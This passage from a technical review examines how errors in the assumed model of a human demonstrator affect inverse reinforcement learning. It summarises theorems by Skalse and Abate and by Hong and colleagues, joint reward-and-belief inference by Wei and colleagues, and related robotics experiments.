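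Attempts to learn part of the planner have had mixed results. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, summarise two. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that an irrational expert can be more informative than an optimal one if the type of irrationality is known. This can happen because an expert with a known flaw may err more often when little is at stake, and those mistakes carry information about the reward.

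So some assumption about the planner is unavoidable, and the practical question is how wrong it can be before the reward becomes useless.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate determine which errors three common models of the expert can tolerate, in finite environments with unlimited data. They count a learned reward as correct if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order. A model tolerates an error if the learned reward is still correct whatever the true reward is.

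| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Wrong noise level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong noise level only |

In both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. The Boltzmann-rational model calculates that value assuming the expert chooses perfectly from the next step on, whereas the maximum causal entropy model assumes later choices are noisy too and counts their variety as a benefit.

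Confusing a maximum entropy agent with a Boltzmann-rational one can reverse the inferred ranking of rewards. Suppose an agent chooses between a corridor with one door, worth 1, and a hall with ten doors, each worth 0. A maximum entropy agent values the hall at log 10, or about 2.3, and enters it 79% of the time. An algorithm that assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational would infer that the hall's doors are worth 1.3 more than the corridor's.

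Almost no sensible model is robust to any error in the discount or the dynamics. In 2022 Skalse and Abate still expected that a nearly correct discount would give a nearly correct ranking. They tested this in a second paper, which replaces the yes-or-no criterion with a STARC distance. The distance is scaled here so that 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking and about 0.5 means no relation.

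*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be within a distance of less than 0.5 from the true reward. The theorem covers every model of the expert in which reward shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next.

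Shaping explains why. Suppose a person's discount is 0.98 and the algorithm assumes 0.99. The person behaves identically under r and under

r + 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

At a discount of 0.99, the added part is ordinary shaping minus 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in one room and 0 elsewhere, the new reward includes a penalty of 10 for every step that ends in that room. If Φ is −1,000 there, it includes a bonus of 10. The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the algorithm returns the same reward, which must be badly wrong in at least one of them. Bringing the two discounts closer together doesn't help, because a larger Φ can produce penalties and bonuses of the same size.

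A similar theorem applies to the expert's beliefs about the dynamics. A reward of 1,000 for one outcome and −1,000 for another averages zero for an expert who thinks the two are equally likely. If the real odds are 51 to 49 in favor of the first, the average is 20.

These examples need enormous rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the class of rewards might avoid some of the problem. If rewards must lie between -1 and 1, the size of Φ is at most 100 in the discount example, which limits the spurious bonus or penalty to 1. With discounts only 0.001 apart, the limit is 0.1. A bonus or penalty of that size would still outweigh any smaller differences in the true reward. The restricted class must also contain the true reward.

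Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging by this measure. If one action is worth 0.01 more than another, a maximum entropy expert takes it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, 49.75% of the time. The two rewards rank the actions in opposite orders, so the distance between them is the maximum, but the behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. In a single choice, the person loses at most 0.01 if the two rewards are confused, and the distance exaggerates the problem because it ignores scale. For a robot that makes 1,000 choices per episode, differences of 0.01 can add up to 10.

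Both papers study the worst case, so their results rule out certain guarantees but don't show what usually happens. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the equivalence-class results to wider families of behavioural models and discusses transfer.

### When the reward error is bounded

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe the reward with parameters θ and measure the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ\*. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's real policy π\* and the assumed policy π̃.

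With continuous actions, for any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator arbitrarily close to the assumed model for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. This demonstrator's action probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Making an interval a trillionth wide a billion times more likely moves only about 0.1% of the probability, but a demonstrated action inside it also becomes a billion times more likely. If the demonstrator deviates in this way only under certain rewards, the demonstration is overwhelming evidence for those rewards, but an algorithm that uses the assumed model doesn't take that evidence into account.

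Hong and colleagues consider such a person unrealistic, and it is hard to disagree. Their main theorem excludes these cases by requiring both policies to be *strongly log-concave*. Plotted against the reward parameters, the log-probability of any action must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Then, averaged over possible sets of demonstrations,

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

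where the average on the right is over the states the person visits. With c = 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2 in the parameters. Because the left side is squared, halving the divergence lowers this limit on the parameter error by only about 30%.

They also bound the divergence for two particular biases. For false beliefs about the dynamics, the bound is

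2|A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and Δ_P the largest total error in the believed transition probabilities from any one state and action. With four actions, rewards up to 1, a discount of 0.99 and Δ_P = 0.01, this gives 800, which is far too large to be useful. The corresponding bound for discounts of 0.99 and 0.98 is 400. These formulas show that the divergence must shrink as the bias does, but at long horizons they don't guarantee that it is small.

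Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, measure the distance between rewards in a way that can misrepresent how they rank policies, and leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the uniqueness assumption is strong and give a simple navigation task that violates log-concavity.

The two sets of theorems are compatible because strong log-concavity rules out any parameter change that leaves behaviour unchanged. Shaping is such a change, and the theorem about discounts depends on shaping. The optimistic bound can therefore apply to a reward with a few well-chosen parameters, but not to a neural network that can represent arbitrary shaping. Strong log-concavity also concerns how the expert would act under rewards other than their own, so demonstrations of one task can't confirm it.

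### From gridworlds to ten human pilots

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction in three gridworlds where the algorithm had to infer θ, the only unknown number in the reward. An agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth θ. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated that risk or discounted the future too steeply. In both cases, a small divergence between the assumed and real policies led to a small error in the inferred θ.

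The next experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The state and actions were continuous, and the unknown number was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots had false beliefs about engine power, and others had stopped training early. The relationship was again stable.

For the human test, the experimenters made the actions discrete so that people could play more easily. They collected trajectories from ten people and used behaviour cloning to fit one policy to all of them. These pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The experimenters then started with a near-optimal model of the pilot and mixed in more and more of the cloned human policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model approached the human policy, with no sign that a small modelling error could cause a very large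 reward error.

This is encouraging because the bias came from real people and wasn't designed to suit the theorem. But the reward class made the problem much easier. The algorithm was given the goal of landing on a pad and had to infer only the pad's location, so it couldn't misidentify a shaping term or a habit as a goal. Fitting one cloned policy to all ten people also hid the differences between them. The experiment supports improving models of human behaviour when the form of the reward is known, but it doesn't test whether IRL can infer what a person wants from an open-ended class of rewards.

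### Inferring the reward and the beliefs together

Another response to misspecification is to let the algorithm infer what the expert believes about the dynamics. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for continuous control with recorded data. They choose a reward and a believed dynamics model P̂ to maximise the average over the data of

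log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

Here π is the optimal policy for the candidate reward under dynamics P̂. The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs together explain the expert's actions. The second, which comes from the prior, measures how well those beliefs match what really happened. A large λ means the algorithm assumes a well-informed expert.

The two-bin example shows why the second term is necessary. The operator's choices depend on the far bin's value multiplied by the success rate she expects. A value of 2.93 with an expected success rate of 90% gives the same product, 2.64, as a value of 5.28 with an expected rate of 50%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that one can't otherwise distinguish a high reward from false optimism, and that their prior helps only "to some extent". In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, λ is a normative assumption.

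Wei and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true one in a gridworld experiment. The algorithm received 100 trajectories of an expert walking to a corner of a 5 × 5 grid. They converted each reward into a probability distribution over the squares, so the true reward became a probability of 1 on the corner.

| Method | Probability on the true goal |
|---|---|
| Dynamics learned first, then the reward | 0.36 |
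| Joint inference, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint inference, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint inference, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

Every version gave the corner the highest reward but less than half of the probability. With the smallest λ, the inferred beliefs included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, so the algorithm attributed part of the expert's behaviour to false optimism. The paper describes no false beliefs for this expert, so the experiment favours a larger λ and doesn't show that the method can detect a real misconception.

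Wei and colleagues tested their two algorithms on three simulated MuJoCo robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. They gave each algorithm ten expert trajectories from D4RL, a public collection of recorded data, and a larger set of transitions of mixed quality. They used three of these larger sets per robot, which made nine settings, and ran training five times in each. Their algorithms outperformed the alternatives in six settings and came very close to the best in two more.

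These tests score the learned policy by its return in the real environment. This measures imitation from recorded data, but the experiments don't compare the learned reward or the inferred beliefs with the true ones. With a large λ, the inferred beliefs no longer plausibly describe the expert. They match the recorded transitions closely, but elsewhere training pushes them towards the dynamics that would be worst for the learner. This pessimism keeps the policy from exploiting errors in the dynamics model, but there is no reason to think the expert shared it. Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

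### Why the usual expert is a favourable case

In the standard benchmark, the three assumptions that could be wrong for the operator, about discount, dynamics and noise, are normally close to correct. The experimenter chose the expert's discount and can give the same one to the IRL algorithm. The expert practised in the simulator that the learner will use, so it has adapted to the real dynamics. Its noise may also have the assumed form, because SAC trains a policy to maximise reward plus entropy. In the f-IRL and EvIL experiments, the learner used the same algorithm as the expert, so it could find much the same kinds of behaviour.

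The benchmark also guarantees that a true reward exists, but a person may not have one. Someone guiding a robot arm may get tired, change their mind halfway or respond to something that the sensors don't record, so there may be no fixed function of joint angles and torques that describes what they wanted. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021) as showing observable differences between human data and data generated under the standard assumptions. Yet *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) describes IRL as assuming that the demonstration is perfect.

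Recent robotics methods can use demonstrations effectively without identifying the demonstrator's goal. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) starts from human movements, but its reward is a hand-written measure of how closely the robot tracks them. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and Gruner (2026) instead learned a reward from expert demonstrations and used it to improve a large pretrained policy on a real robot arm. The policy succeeded at its task after less than 30 minutes of practice. They constructed the initial reward so that the cloned policy was already optimal for it. This avoids the usual drop in performance when reinforcement learning begins, but the reward initially describes the policy, whatever the demonstrator's goal was.

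The 2026 study of human reaching by Mehrdad and colleagues comes closer to measuring what people want, since it fitted a cost to real, continuous movements. But it assumes that people move optimally for some weighted combination of its candidate cost terms. If people instead misjudge how heavy their own arm is, that mistake could distort the fitted weights, even if the weights still predict their movements well.
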